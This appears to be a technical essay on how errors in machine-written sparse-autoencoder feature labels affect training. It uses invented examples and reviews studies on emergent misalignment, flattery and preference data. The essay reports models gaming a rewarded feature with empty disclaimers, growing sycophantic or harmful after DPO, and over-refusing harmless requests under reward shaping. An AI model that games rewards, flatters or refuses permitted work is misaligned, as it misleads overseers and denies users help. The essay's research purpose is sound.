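In this invented example, a team wants its assistant to flatter people less, so it penalizes a feature labelled "flattery" with $\lambda=\beta=0.1$. The feature is active at strength 2 on most flattering replies, but also on replies that encourage a struggling learner, and it is inactive on some flattering replies. The "before" column shows what the model would write without the penalty.

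| Kind of reply | Feature strength | Before | Weight multiplied by | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters, feature active | 2 | 10% | 0.135 | 1.6% |
| Encourages a struggling learner | 2 | 5% | 0.135 | 0.8% |
| Flatters, feature inactive | 0 | 4% | 1 | 4.6% |
| Anything else | 0 | 81% | 1 | 93.1% |

After the multiplication, the weights add up to only 0.87, so dividing by 0.87 makes them probabilities again. That division makes undetected flattery more common, even though the penalty doesn't apply to it.

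The penalty reduces total flattery from 14% to 6.2%, but a feature that was active on all flattery and nothing else would have reduced it to 2.2% and left encouragement at 5.7%. The team may not notice the difference, because the feature's average activation falls by 84% while flattery falls by only 56%, and three-quarters of the remaining flattery is the kind the feature doesn't detect.

A heavier penalty mostly makes things worse. Doubling $\lambda$ reduces total flattery only from 6.2% to 4.9%, but cuts encouragement from 0.8% to 0.1%. No penalty weight would bring flattery below 4.7%.

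Even an accurate label wouldn't prevent every side effect, because the factor applies to the whole reply. If flattering replies also tend to be patient, penalizing flattery makes patience rarer too. Bhalla and colleagues' scheme treats the reward as a sum of terms for each concept, which requires the concepts to be statistically independent. In their experiments, interventions often also affected related styles.

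### Why rewarding a feature carries different risks

Suppose the same feature had been labeled "encouragement" and the team had decided to reward it. The sign in the exponent changes, so replies that activate the feature now have their weight multiplied by 7.4. Encouragement rises from 5% to 19%, as the team hoped, but flattery with the feature active also rises, from 10% to 38%.

A penalty has a limit because a feature's activation can't go below zero. If the penalty eliminated the 15% of replies that activate the feature, every other kind of reply would become only 18% more common. A reward has no such limit because a feature's activation has no fixed ceiling.

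A feature might be inactive on 999 replies in 1,000 and active at strength 10 on the other, an odd reply that nobody saw when checking the label. With $\lambda=\beta$, a penalty would practically eliminate that reply. A reward would multiply its weight relative to the others by about 22,000, so it would make up 96% of the best model's replies. This outcome isn't certain, because training has to sample such a reply before it can reinforce it, but a long training run has many chances to do so.

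Penalizing something rare and valuable can still do serious harm. A reader would quickly notice all the flattery in the rewarded assistant's replies, but could more easily miss the lack of encouragement in the penalized assistant's.

### How each kind of error affects training

The effect of a label error also depends on what the developer does with the feature. The table covers the case where the developer is trying to discourage what the label describes.

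| Fault in the label | Penalizing the feature | Filtering the training data | Ablating the feature during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Cases the feature misses keep their full reward | Those cases stay in the data | The model can learn those cases through other features |
| Too narrow | Behaviour the label doesn't mention becomes rarer | Examples of that behaviour disappear | The model learns without some information about that behaviour |
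| False | Unrelated behaviour becomes rarer | Unrelated examples disappear | The model loses unrelated information while it trains |
| Omits the feature's effect on output | Little harm if the label is right about the activating text | Little harm, for the same reason | The model loses a push towards words the label doesn't mention |
| Shared with other features | Only the chosen feature's cases become rarer | Only the chosen feature's cases disappear | Other features may still carry the concept |

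The flattery feature's label has two of these faults. It is too narrow because it leaves out encouragement, and too broad because it covers flattery that the feature misses.

Filtering usually limits the damage from a false label. If a developer removes good examples by mistake, the model doesn't learn from them, but nothing pushes it to do the opposite. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, filtering could only block a behaviour, while reward shaping could also strengthen one beyond what the model would have learned from the data. Filtering also typically uses a cut-off, so weak activations have no effect.

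Some errors do little harm to filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that removing tokens related to unwanted capabilities from a model's pretraining data worked without perfect labels. Their labels mark text for training a classifier, so the result doesn't directly apply to feature descriptions. They also warn that some highly influential tokens could get past the classifier because their influence is harder to trace.

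The effect of ablating a feature depends on whether the model uses it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines GPT-2 on sentences where it must work out who received something. A feature whose automated label one person read as "cryptographic keys" was associated with failures, but ablating it gave a negative result. This doesn't rule out a cause that involves several features or an earlier layer. A developer who had ablated that feature during training to prevent the failures would probably have gained nothing, even if the label was right.

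### Ten features at once

Developers may act on several features together, and the chance of a mistake grows quickly. In the audit of 50 labels, 38% were inadequate and 4% were false. If those rates apply to ten chosen features, and each label fails independently of the others, then

$$0.62^{10}\approx0.008\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.96^{10}\approx0.66$$

The chance that all ten labels are adequate would be 0.8%, and the chance that none is false would be 66%. False labels and labels with the wrong scope together made up 18% of the audit, so the chance that none of the ten has either problem would be 14%.

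Assuming that labels fail independently is a strong assumption. The same explainer usually writes all the labels from the same kind of evidence, so labels on similar subjects may well fail together. That would make a set with no inadequate labels more likely. In the extreme case, where all ten labels fail or none do, all ten would be adequate 62% of the time. But the expected number of inadequate labels is still 3.8 out of ten, and labels that fail together may push training in the same wrong direction.

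The effects of penalties on several features also multiply. If three of the ten features are active at strength 2 on encouraging replies, and $\lambda=\beta$ for each, the weight of those replies falls by a factor of $e^{6}$, or about 400. With one such feature, it would fall by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4.

When features tend to be active together, a developer can accidentally apply nearly the same penalty twice. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes an autoencoder for preference data with only 32 features. GPT-5 wrote each feature's description from five pairs of responses. Many features were strongly correlated and got almost identical descriptions, and the paper reports difficulty reproducing the features that Movva and colleagues had reported earlier with the same method. A developer who had penalized one of these correlated features might also penalize another because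 its similar description seemed to confirm the first.

### Why striking labels are more often wrong

Some label errors overstate a feature's importance, and others understate it. Even if both are equally common, a developer searching for deception or manipulation will act only on the errors that overstate it.

In the earlier example of a search for "deception", 65 of the 75 results were wrong. Filtering the labels by score would only partly solve this. Suppose a scorer gets 85% of passages right with a correct label and 70% with a wrong one, and the test has 14 passages, as in SAEBench. Keeping only labels with at least 13 right answers would leave about 3.6 of the ten correct labels and 3.1 of the 65 wrong ones. The share of wrong labels would fall from 87% to 46%, but the developer would also lose most of the correctly labeled features.

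A wrong label becomes a wrong training signal because wrong labels have many more chances to score well by luck. A larger autoencoder gives a developer more features to search and so more chances to find a label that sounds exactly right.

### When a second model sorts the labels

Some studies have a second language model sort thousands of labels into categories, and then draw conclusions about each category. A feature can end up in the wrong category because its label is wrong, or because the second model misclassifies a correct label.

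Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used this approach to study what preference training rewards. Their system, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), leaves a Gemma 2 model unchanged and trains a small network called an adapter. At each token, the adapter reads the activation in one layer and raises or lowers sparse autoencoder features to make preferred responses more likely. The adapter can affect the model's output only through those features, so the researchers could see which ones it used.

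They took the features' labels from Neuronpedia, without quality scores. They then had the language model DeepSeek V3 classify each label twice, once by whether it concerned alignment (including honesty, harm and refusals) and once by whether it concerned style (including punctuation, lists and code formatting).

The adapter lowered alignment features' share of all active features by 44% in the 2-billion-parameter model and by 54% in the 9-billion-parameter one, and raised style features' share by 155% and 256%. Ferrao and colleagues then turned off the adapter's changes to one category at a time. Turning off the style changes raised the training loss (lower is better) from 2.58 to 5.12 in the smaller model and from 2.46 to 3.21 in the larger one. Turning off the alignment changes raised it to 2.63 and 2.67. They conclude that preference training rewards presentation as a stand-in for quality.

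To check the sorting, one of the researchers sorted 300 labels per category and model by hand, without seeing DeepSeek's answers.

| Category | DeepSeek's choices that the person agreed with | Person's choices that DeepSeek found |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, smaller model | 27 of 49 (55%) | 27 of 51 (53%) |
| Style, smaller model | 69 of 74 (93%) | 69 of 94 (73%) |
| Alignment, larger model | 27 of 51 (53%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
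| Style, larger model | 23 of 28 (82%) | 23 of 67 (34%) |

A person who reviewed the labels that DeepSeek put under alignment judged that nearly half didn't belong there. This person read the same labels as DeepSeek, not the passages that activate the features, so the check couldn't catch mistakes in the labels themselves. If 55% of the sorting is right and 4% of labels are false, about 53% of the features in the category concern alignment. If 18% of labels are false or have the wrong scope, and each of these errors puts a feature in the wrong category, the share is about 45%. Both figures assume that sorting errors and label errors are independent.

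The finding about style holds up fairly well. Ferrao and colleagues recalculated the effect per feature, assuming that every wrongly included feature had no effect. In the smaller model, a style feature still mattered 22 times as much as an alignment feature, down from 37 times before the recalculation. In the larger model, it mattered about three times as much. The adapter's replies also support the finding, since they contain run-together words and scattered bold markers. The claim that training suppresses alignment concepts is weaker because about half of the features in that category may concern something else.

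Single labels were sometimes a poor guide to what the adapter was doing. On questions about Broadway actors, the names of American states and the music of the 1920s, the feature the adapter amplified most had a label about legal proceedings and evidence, although the replies shown aren't about law. Ferrao and colleagues think the feature helps impose a rigid format on any text, which is plausible, but a reader couldn't infer that from the label.

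The researchers also used the categories to limit a second round of training, in which new adapters couldn't adjust any feature sorted as style. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the smaller model and from 62.1 to 62.8 in the larger one. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 7.1% to 2.0% in the smaller model but rose from zero to 18.6% in the larger one.

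Sorting errors make these results hard to interpret. In the smaller model, features sorted as style accounted for about half of all activation strength, so the category probably included much more than style. In the larger model, DeepSeek had found only a third of the style labels that the person did, so the new adapter may still have been able to adjust most style features.

Both adapters also made the models much worse at open-ended writing. The larger model won 34.7% of comparisons on a standard test before training, compared with 0.2% after training with the ordinary adapter and 5.6% with the restricted one. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter could push style features to extreme values because the training method, SimPO, has no KL penalty.

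*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* also relies on sorted labels. It doesn't report any human check of the sorting, and its percentages come from much smaller samples, of 10 to 50 features each. For example, among the features that training on logical inference had disrupted in a late layer, code was the largest category at 40%, or four of the ten features.

The sorting instructions also create a bias. The sorting model, GPT-5.4-mini, had to put any feature that seemed unrelated to an assistant's abilities into a category called "collateral". A false or garbled label will often seem unrelated, so label errors would tend to enlarge this category. The study uses the category's size as evidence that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task.

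*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), which compares features with human brain activity, reports a more careful check. GPT-4 sorted the features into five categories, and Claude 3 Opus independently re-sorted 200 of them. The researchers also moved some features to random categories and repeated their analysis. These tests show whether a result depends on one model's judgment and whether it can withstand random mistakes. Random changes wouldn't reveal a bias like the one towards "collateral", where the mistakes all go in the same direction.

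### When a "good reasoning" feature tracks finished answers

Another approach is to sort features by their correlation with human preferences instead of by their labels. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* counts a feature as positive if its activation correlates positively with those preferences, and negative if it correlates negatively. GPT-4o's label for one positive feature mentions privacy, respect and responsible communication. People tended to prefer responses with that feature, but they may have preferred them for some other quality that usually comes with it.

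In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in features that seemed to represent good reasoning. They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from earlier reinforcement learning, and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these texts. The full set of features didn't separate the two groups, but a small selection separated them cleanly. Labeling these features "good reasoning" would have been natural.

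The solutions also differed in simpler ways. The high-reward ones had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the low-reward ones. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% put the final answer in a box and 100% properly closed the reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only these three features reached an AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier based on words and phrases reached 0.83, or 0.75 on solutions held back for testing.

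Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete. This is likely, but the evidence is indirect because these classifiers used the text, not the features. The word-based classifier also did just as well after the researchers removed phrases linked to the final answer, so the two groups must differ in other vocabulary too. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text, without these solutions, had no features that separated the groups. This suggests the clean separation came from fitting and selecting features on the same 2,000 solutions. These results show that the separation is not proof of a reasoning feature.

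The researchers didn't train a model to raise these features, but the formula shows what could happen. Suppose that half of a model's solutions are high-reward, and that a feature labelled "good reasoning" is active at strength 2 when a solution has a boxed answer and inactive otherwise. Rewarding the feature with $\lambda=\beta$ would raise the share of solutions with a box from 84% to 97%, but the share of high-reward solutions only from 50% to 58%. Even a very large weight couldn't raise the high-reward share above 59%, because most low-reward solutions also have a box.

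## What has happened when features were chosen by label for training?

In several experiments, researchers have chosen features, groups of features or similar directions by their meaning and used them to change what a model learned, in some cases with large effects. But they rarely relied on a machine-written label alone. They usually read the passages it was based on, or built a direction from examples of the behaviour they had in mind. The results are therefore good evidence about careful selection, but only indirect evidence about trusting a label.

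### Removing features by hand

In an early example, Marks and colleagues tested their method, SHIFT, on a classifier they had trained to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training biographies were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely largely on gender. Marks and colleagues found the features that most influenced its answers, read passages that activated each one, and removed the features that seemed irrelevant to profession. The edited classifier did much better on biographies where gender did not predict profession.

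People made those decisions while looking at the passages, and gender is fairly easy to recognize in a feature because of words like "she" and "he". SAEBench automated the procedure to compare many autoencoders faster. In one version of the test, a language model, instead of a person, judges which features concern the irrelevant trait. If it misjudges a feature, the harm can be measured by the classifier's accuracy on balanced biographies. A developer who rewards a feature for "honesty" has no comparable test with known answers.

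### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) uses the same kind of judgment during training. With the unwanted directions deleted, the model has to solve the training task by other means, as kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues explain in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). If $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation and $\mathbf{v}$ is an unwanted direction of length 1, the ablated activation is

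$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

The ablation keeps the later layers from receiving anything along $\mathbf{v}$, so the training updates can't use it. After fine-tuning, developers run the model without the ablation.

The researchers looked for unwanted directions in two ways. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by several methods and read the passages that most strongly activated the top ones. They also fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations varied most. They then read the texts at either end of each direction. Neither approach used data from the situations in which they later tested the model.

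The main task was emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some of the directions found were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. Ablating the chosen principal components reduced the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and by a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Ablating autoencoder features also helped, but less. The models could still write insecure code, which the fine-tuning data taught. Training on fewer examples instead left the models much more misaligned for the same amount of insecure code, so ablation wasn't just slowing down learning.

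### What reading the examples added

On the Qwen model, kh4dien and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which features and components to ablate. They took the top-ranked ones without reading them, picked at random, or picked the ones they judged to be bad after reading examples. Ablating the ones they judged to be bad reduced misalignment more than either alternative, for both features and components.

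Choosing directions by meaning did improve the training. It makes sense that ranking wasn't enough, because a ranking finds directions that matter to the fine-tuned model, and some of those presumably help it write the code. Someone still has to work out which ones represent something unwanted.

But the researchers read passages, which contain much more information than a one-line label. They also tried automated interpretation to save time, but found it ["still not as good as human interpretation"](#).

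kh4dien and colleagues call better automation an important step towards using the method at scale. This is the closest anyone in these experiments comes to measuring what label quality costs. It doesn't separate wrong descriptions from bad decisions based on correct ones, however, so it can't supply an error rate for labels.

Ablation is also more forgiving than a reward, so the same mistakes would probably do more harm if someone rewarded the chosen features.

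### A task where no label would have helped

The researchers also tested CAFT on multiple-choice tasks with a misleading pattern in every training example. In one task, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but the right answer always matched the gender stereotype for a profession. In the others, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, such as sports and sentiment, and the model had to learn which one to ignore. The test reversed the pattern, so a model that had learned the wrong rule would get nearly everything wrong.

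Ablating features for gender, or for the topic the model was meant to ignore, raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Autoencoder features worked better than principal components on these tasks, whereas principal components worked better for insecure code.

In the one combination that failed, the model had to distinguish a question about subject–verb agreement from one about pronouns. The researchers had trouble finding features that represented one kind of grammar without the other. A more accurate label wouldn't have helped, because there was no suitable feature to label.

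CAFT also doesn't determine what the model learns instead. The model may learn to get around the ablation, or learn another unwanted behaviour that the ablation doesn't cover. For emergent misalignment, kh4dien and colleagues expect training on examples of good behaviour to work better where such examples are available.

### From features to a map of the data

CAFT starts from a known problem, whereas Bhalla and colleagues wanted to find out, before training, what a preference dataset would teach a model. They used an autoencoder with about 65,000 features, trained on a version of Llama 3.1 8B, to study Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models.

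Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active on the same texts. They kept the most closely related 1% of feature pairs and found 814 tightly connected groups among them. Separately, they sorted the preference pairs into 512 groups by which features appeared in either response, ignoring which response was chosen. Two preference pairs about the same subject can therefore be in the same group even if one favours a refusal and the other favours compliance. If the sorting had taken the choice into account, the groups would already have reflected the result the researchers were looking for.

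For each preference pair and feature group, they calculated a score $u$. It is the share of the group's features that are noticeably active only in the chosen response, minus the share noticeably active only in the rejected one. If three of ten features appear only in the chosen response and one appears only in the rejected response, $u$ is 0.2. They then compared the average inside each data group with the average elsewhere:

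$$\Delta=\bar u_{\text{inside}}-\bar u_{\text{outside}}$$

A large positive $\Delta$ suggests that this part of the dataset will teach the model more of whatever the features represent. Subtracting the outside average removes effects common to the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer.

There are more than 400,000 combinations of feature group and data group, so some will look striking by chance. The researchers keep only combinations whose effect has the same sign in both halves of the data. They then rank the remaining combinations by the smaller of the two effects, which matters more because pure noise would pass the sign test half the time. A second version of the pipeline starts from groups of similar prompts and searches for changes in the responses to them.

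A language model labels the data groups only at the end. For each group, it reads the last 600 characters of 50 prompts, 30 typical of the group and 20 random, and writes a title, a description and some keywords. These labels only help people navigate an interactive map of the data and don't affect the groups or the statistics.

A poor label can still make someone overlook a group or misjudge it. This can happen because the procedure forms the groups from features of the responses but labels them from the prompts. The last 600 characters of a long prompt may also omit something important, such as a fictional setting at the start used to excuse a harmful request.

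### What an R² of 0.9 tests

To check their predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They had the models from before and after DPO answer Dolci prompts, then ran the autoencoder on the answers to see which groups of features had become more or less active. The R² between predicted and observed changes was 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and 0.58 for the version that starts from prompts.

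Goodfire, the company that did the research, is building the method into Silico, its platform for model developers. *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's post announcing the work, presents the 0.9 as a measure of how well the method predicts which behaviours training will amplify or suppress.

But the researchers measured both the prediction and the outcome in features, so R² would still be 0.9 if all the labels were shuffled and a group about refusals became "poetry". The result is strong evidence that features change in the direction the data suggest, but not that their labels are true. If the Dart feature labeled "web development" were more common in chosen responses, the method could correctly predict that the feature would become more active, and a reader would wrongly expect more help with websites.

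Other results do test the descriptions, because they measure behaviour without the autoencoder. After exploring the map, the researchers expected DPO to make the model comply with more harmful requests, and standard safety tests confirmed it. They also expected four narrower changes, including flattery in response to nonsensical physics questions, and found all four. These five results support the descriptions of those groups, but they can't establish how accurate the hundreds of other labels are, because people selected the five after reading the underlying data.

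### Traits the researchers planted themselves

Before trying to remove real problems, Bhalla and colleagues tested their interventions on traits they had added on purpose: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, refusal to take a position, and a habit of bringing goblins into explanations. They rewrote about 5% of the responses in the model's earlier fine-tuning data, and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs so that the chosen response had the trait and the rejected one didn't. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions.

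They then repeated the training with reward shaping, steering, inoculation prompting or filtering of individual tokens. All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits overall. Token filtering was less reliable for traits such as formality, which are spread across a whole response, than for goblins, a trait that can be identified by a particular word.

None of this depended on an automated label, because the researchers already knew which trait each direction was meant to represent. They had GPT-4.1-mini write responses with and without the trait, and used the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction. Usually the order is reversed, and a language model tries to describe a feature that an autoencoder has already found. A direction built from contrasting responses can still pick up other differences between the two sets.

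Goodfire presents the goblin test as proof that its method can find and fix a known problem. The training runs are good evidence that the method can fix the problem, but much weaker evidence that it can find it, because they started from a direction built for the known trait.

### One feature for each style

The formatting experiment tests single autoencoder features more directly. DPO on Dolci makes the model use more bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. For each style, Bhalla and colleagues took one feature from a public collection and used it for token filtering, reward shaping or steering. They did the same with other detectors, such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on examples with and without the style. They used a text search to count how often each style appeared, so the measurement didn't depend on a label or a judge.

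Most methods that reduced one style also reduced the others. A linear probe for bold type, for example, behaved much like a detector for heavy formatting in general. The autoencoder features were more selective but removed less formatting overall.

The researchers attribute this to feature splitting, where one feature may cover bold type in Markdown and another may cover bold type in LaTeX. Using all the relevant features together might fix the problem, if someone could find them all.

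### Fewer harmful answers, and more refusals of harmless requests

The largest effects came from trying to restore the model's refusals of harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues built a refusal direction from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, again without using labels. For filtering, they dropped the 5% of preference pairs that most clearly favoured compliance over refusal. For reward shaping, they used the direction to score each response for refusal and added the difference between the two responses' scores to the DPO objective. The table shows the best setting for each method on two of the four models they tested.

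| Model and training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before DPO | 15.7% | 88.8% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.7% | 98.8% | 43.4% |
| DPO with filtering | 15.6% | 96.0% | 42.9% |
| DPO with reward shaping | 4.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| Tulu 3 70B, before DPO | 7.4% | 88.4% | 50.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 19.7% | 97.6% | 62.3% |
| DPO with filtering | 5.0% | 94.0% | 62.2% |
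| DPO with reward shaping | 0.3% | 85.6% | 63.1% |

Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful responses in all four models while keeping most or all of the accuracy gained from DPO. But three of the four models answered fewer harmless requests after training with reward shaping than before DPO, which doesn't fit well with Bhalla and colleagues' description of it as the method that most consistently avoids unnecessary refusals. Filtering was less effective against harmful responses but interfered much less with answering harmless requests, and it looks like a reasonable compromise on the 70-billion-parameter model.

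A developer who rewarded a feature with an accurate "refusal" label could easily get the same side effect.

Steering was less effective. When the researchers steered the chosen responses to strengthen refusal, the trained model became less responsive to the refusal direction, as if it had learned to compensate for the steering. Steering the rejected responses worked better. The researchers left out inoculation prompting because its results were too inconsistent.

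### Behaviours that the interventions left in place

In the experiments closest to acting on labels, the researchers tried to stop the model from learning each of the four narrow behaviours from the map, sometimes by filtering or reweighting the group of examples that the pipeline had found. Each test used 100 prompts.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
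| Naming the benchmark that a description refers to | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Writing a crude kind of fan fiction (average rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Inventing links on sensitive topics (number of links) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praising users for nonsensical physics questions (average rating) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it reversed just 15% of the increase. That reduction came from a plain text search for web addresses, which used no features. The best result for fan fiction also came from a keyword search.

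In the two cases where the researchers removed the group of examples their pipeline had identified, the behaviour ended up slightly more common than after ordinary DPO, at 28% for naming benchmarks and 3.91 for fan fiction. These increases may well be noise, but neither result is an improvement.

False labels are unlikely to explain this, because the fan fiction examples clearly match their description. Bhalla and colleagues think the behaviours are linked to broader ones, so the model can learn them from other examples. They also found a much larger group of similar fan fiction in the data used for the model's earlier fine-tuning. An accurate description of some examples doesn't show that they are the cause of a behaviour, or its only cause.

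Goodfire acknowledges in its post that the interventions only partly reduced the invented links and didn't fully neutralize the flattery. It lists finding better ways to fix such problems among its priorities.

Reward shaping worked better for traits that the researchers could measure cleanly. Increasing the weight made a model steadily more playful, though its benchmark accuracy fell somewhat. The researchers also made a model more poetic by shaping the reward only on about 6,400 pairs that involved creative writing. That model did better on a creative writing test and about as well as before on other benchmarks. For both traits, they started with a description, had a language model act out the trait and its opposite, and calculated a direction from the difference. These results are again stronger evidence about directions built from a description than about labels written for features after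 they are found.

### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, also look for hidden lessons in preference data. They use an embedding model, rather than the activations of the model that will learn from the data, to turn both responses in a pair into vectors. They then subtract one vector from the other and train a very small autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of some quality.

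GPT-5 writes five candidate labels for each feature from pairs of responses on which the feature has high values. GPT-5-mini then reads 300 other pairs on which the feature is active and judges which response fits each label better. A label's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's values. The researchers keep each feature's best label if its fidelity is statistically significant, which is true for an average of 19.6 of the 32 features.

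That is a low bar, because with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. A label with that correlation accounts for only 3% of the variation in its feature. The average fidelity was 0.33. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this and advise people to treat labels as a starting point and look at pairs across the feature's whole range.

Some outside evidence suggests that the labels capture real reasons. Annotators for one dataset had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched the label of at least one active feature, as judged by a language model. The rate was 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

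The most important test used votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. The strongest feature had a label about refusing the user's request, and responses with it won 31 percentage points less often. The researchers read the pairs where this feature had the highest values and found that the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning response was often unsafe. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result.

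Just 1,000 swaps based on a described feature raised accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on the other parts, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't change noticeably.

The label alone wouldn't have justified that correction. "Refuses user's request" applies both to refusing help with a bomb and to refusing help with a birthday card, so the researchers had to read the pairs to find out which kind of refusal the pairs contained. They also changed only the pairs with the highest values, where the label is most likely to fit. The feature is active in 16% of LMArena pairs, but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%. Some of the remaining pairs may contain partial refusals, but reversing every vote on which the feature was active could still have done a lot of damage.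 The experiment stops at a reward model, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with that reward would behave.

Another feature had an accurate label that could still mislead a developer. In a dataset called Community Alignment, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A developer who used this feature to match the annotators' apparent preference might train a model to avoid the subject even when users ask about it.

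The researchers also adjusted the weight of one feature for each annotator. They chose the preference for paragraphs over lists because people disagreed about it most and getting it wrong would do little harm. With 16 conversations per person, this improved a standard measure of how well they could predict that person's choices by only about 1.1%. Still, choosing a feature that would do little harm if it failed is a sensible way to deal with doubtful labels.

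### Changing a weight inside the reward model

SARM goes further and makes the reward itself a weighted sum of features. Its developers train an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discard the later layers, and calculate the reward for a response as

$$r=\sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the final token and $w_i$ is a weight learned from preference pairs. In the 8-billion-parameter version, at most 192 of about 65,000 features can be active at once. Anyone can therefore see which features contributed to a reward, and change a preference by editing a weight.

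*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* reports a test in which the researchers changed the weights of some safety-related features. Rewards shifted substantially in the expected direction on the target dataset and hardly changed on the original one. This is encouraging because the features at least responded to the kind of text their descriptions suggested.

Part of the result follows from the formula, because changing $w_i$ can't affect a response on which feature $i$ is inactive, whatever the feature's label. But if the feature is active on something the label leaves out, the new weight applies there too.

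These descriptions can be loose. In one published example, GPT-4o describes feature 58353 as active in technical or analytical contexts, including calculations, programming and "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme". The passages shown include a chemistry answer, a remark about reusable code and part of a mathematical argument. GPT-4o reports no significant deviations from the pattern, but the pattern is so broad that few passages would count as deviations. Someone who raised the feature's weight to encourage careful calculation would also reward general advice about software.

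## Does a label stay true while the model is trained on its feature?

Suppose a team rewards a feature labeled "admits uncertainty", and the label is accurate when training starts. The label can become inaccurate in two ways. The model may learn to write text, such as a stock disclaimer after every answer, that activates the feature without admitting real uncertainty. Or the model's internal representations may change, so that the fixed autoencoder computes a different activation for the same sentence.

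An invented example shows how fast the first change can happen. Before training, 9.5% of replies honestly admit uncertainty and activate the feature at strength 2, while 0.5% contain an empty disclaimer and activate it at strength 5. The label is right for 95% of the replies that activate the feature. If the reward's weight equals the KL weight, the best model writes honest admissions in 30% of its replies and empty disclaimers in 32%, so the label is right for less than half of the replies that activate the feature. This would happen even if the model represented every sentence as it did before training.

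A formula separates the two changes. Let $s_\theta(y)$ be the feature's score when a model with weights $\theta$ reads response $y$. The average score changes with the weights according to

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[s_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term on the right side makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second changes how the model represents text, so that the same response scores higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each reward as a fixed number and omits the second term, but $s_\theta$ can still drift as a side effect because the weights change at every step. If a frozen copy of the starting model reads the responses, the scoring can't drift, although the responses themselves still can.

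### How far features move during training

SAEPO reads features from the model being trained, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether their fixed autoencoder still worked afterwards. They ran the same mathematics solutions through Qwen3-1.7B-Base before and after training. The similarity between activations and reconstructions fell only from 0.957 to 0.932, and 94.3% of the 1,000 most frequently active features were still in the top 1,000. These results are reassuring about common features, but they don't cover the other 64,536, and a feature can stay in the top 1,000 while becoming active on different tokens.

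Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the sets of active features more directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for 600 steps and gave each saved version the same prompts. The overlap with the starting model's active features fell steadily from 1 to 0.716. With 32 features active at a time, that would leave about 27 in common. The changes were largest in late layers, and the features that gained most were for formatting, such as paragraph breaks. But they trained their autoencoder on activations from all the saved versions, whereas a developer who wants to reward a labelled feature has to choose an autoencoder before the later versions exist.

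Fine-tuning on example answers can move features further. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports that after Gemma 3 1B was trained on 2,000 examples of logical inference, activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original ones, but the feature values had a similarity of only 0.557. Two activations of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 still differ by about 28% of that length, which could easily push features across the threshold at which they become active.

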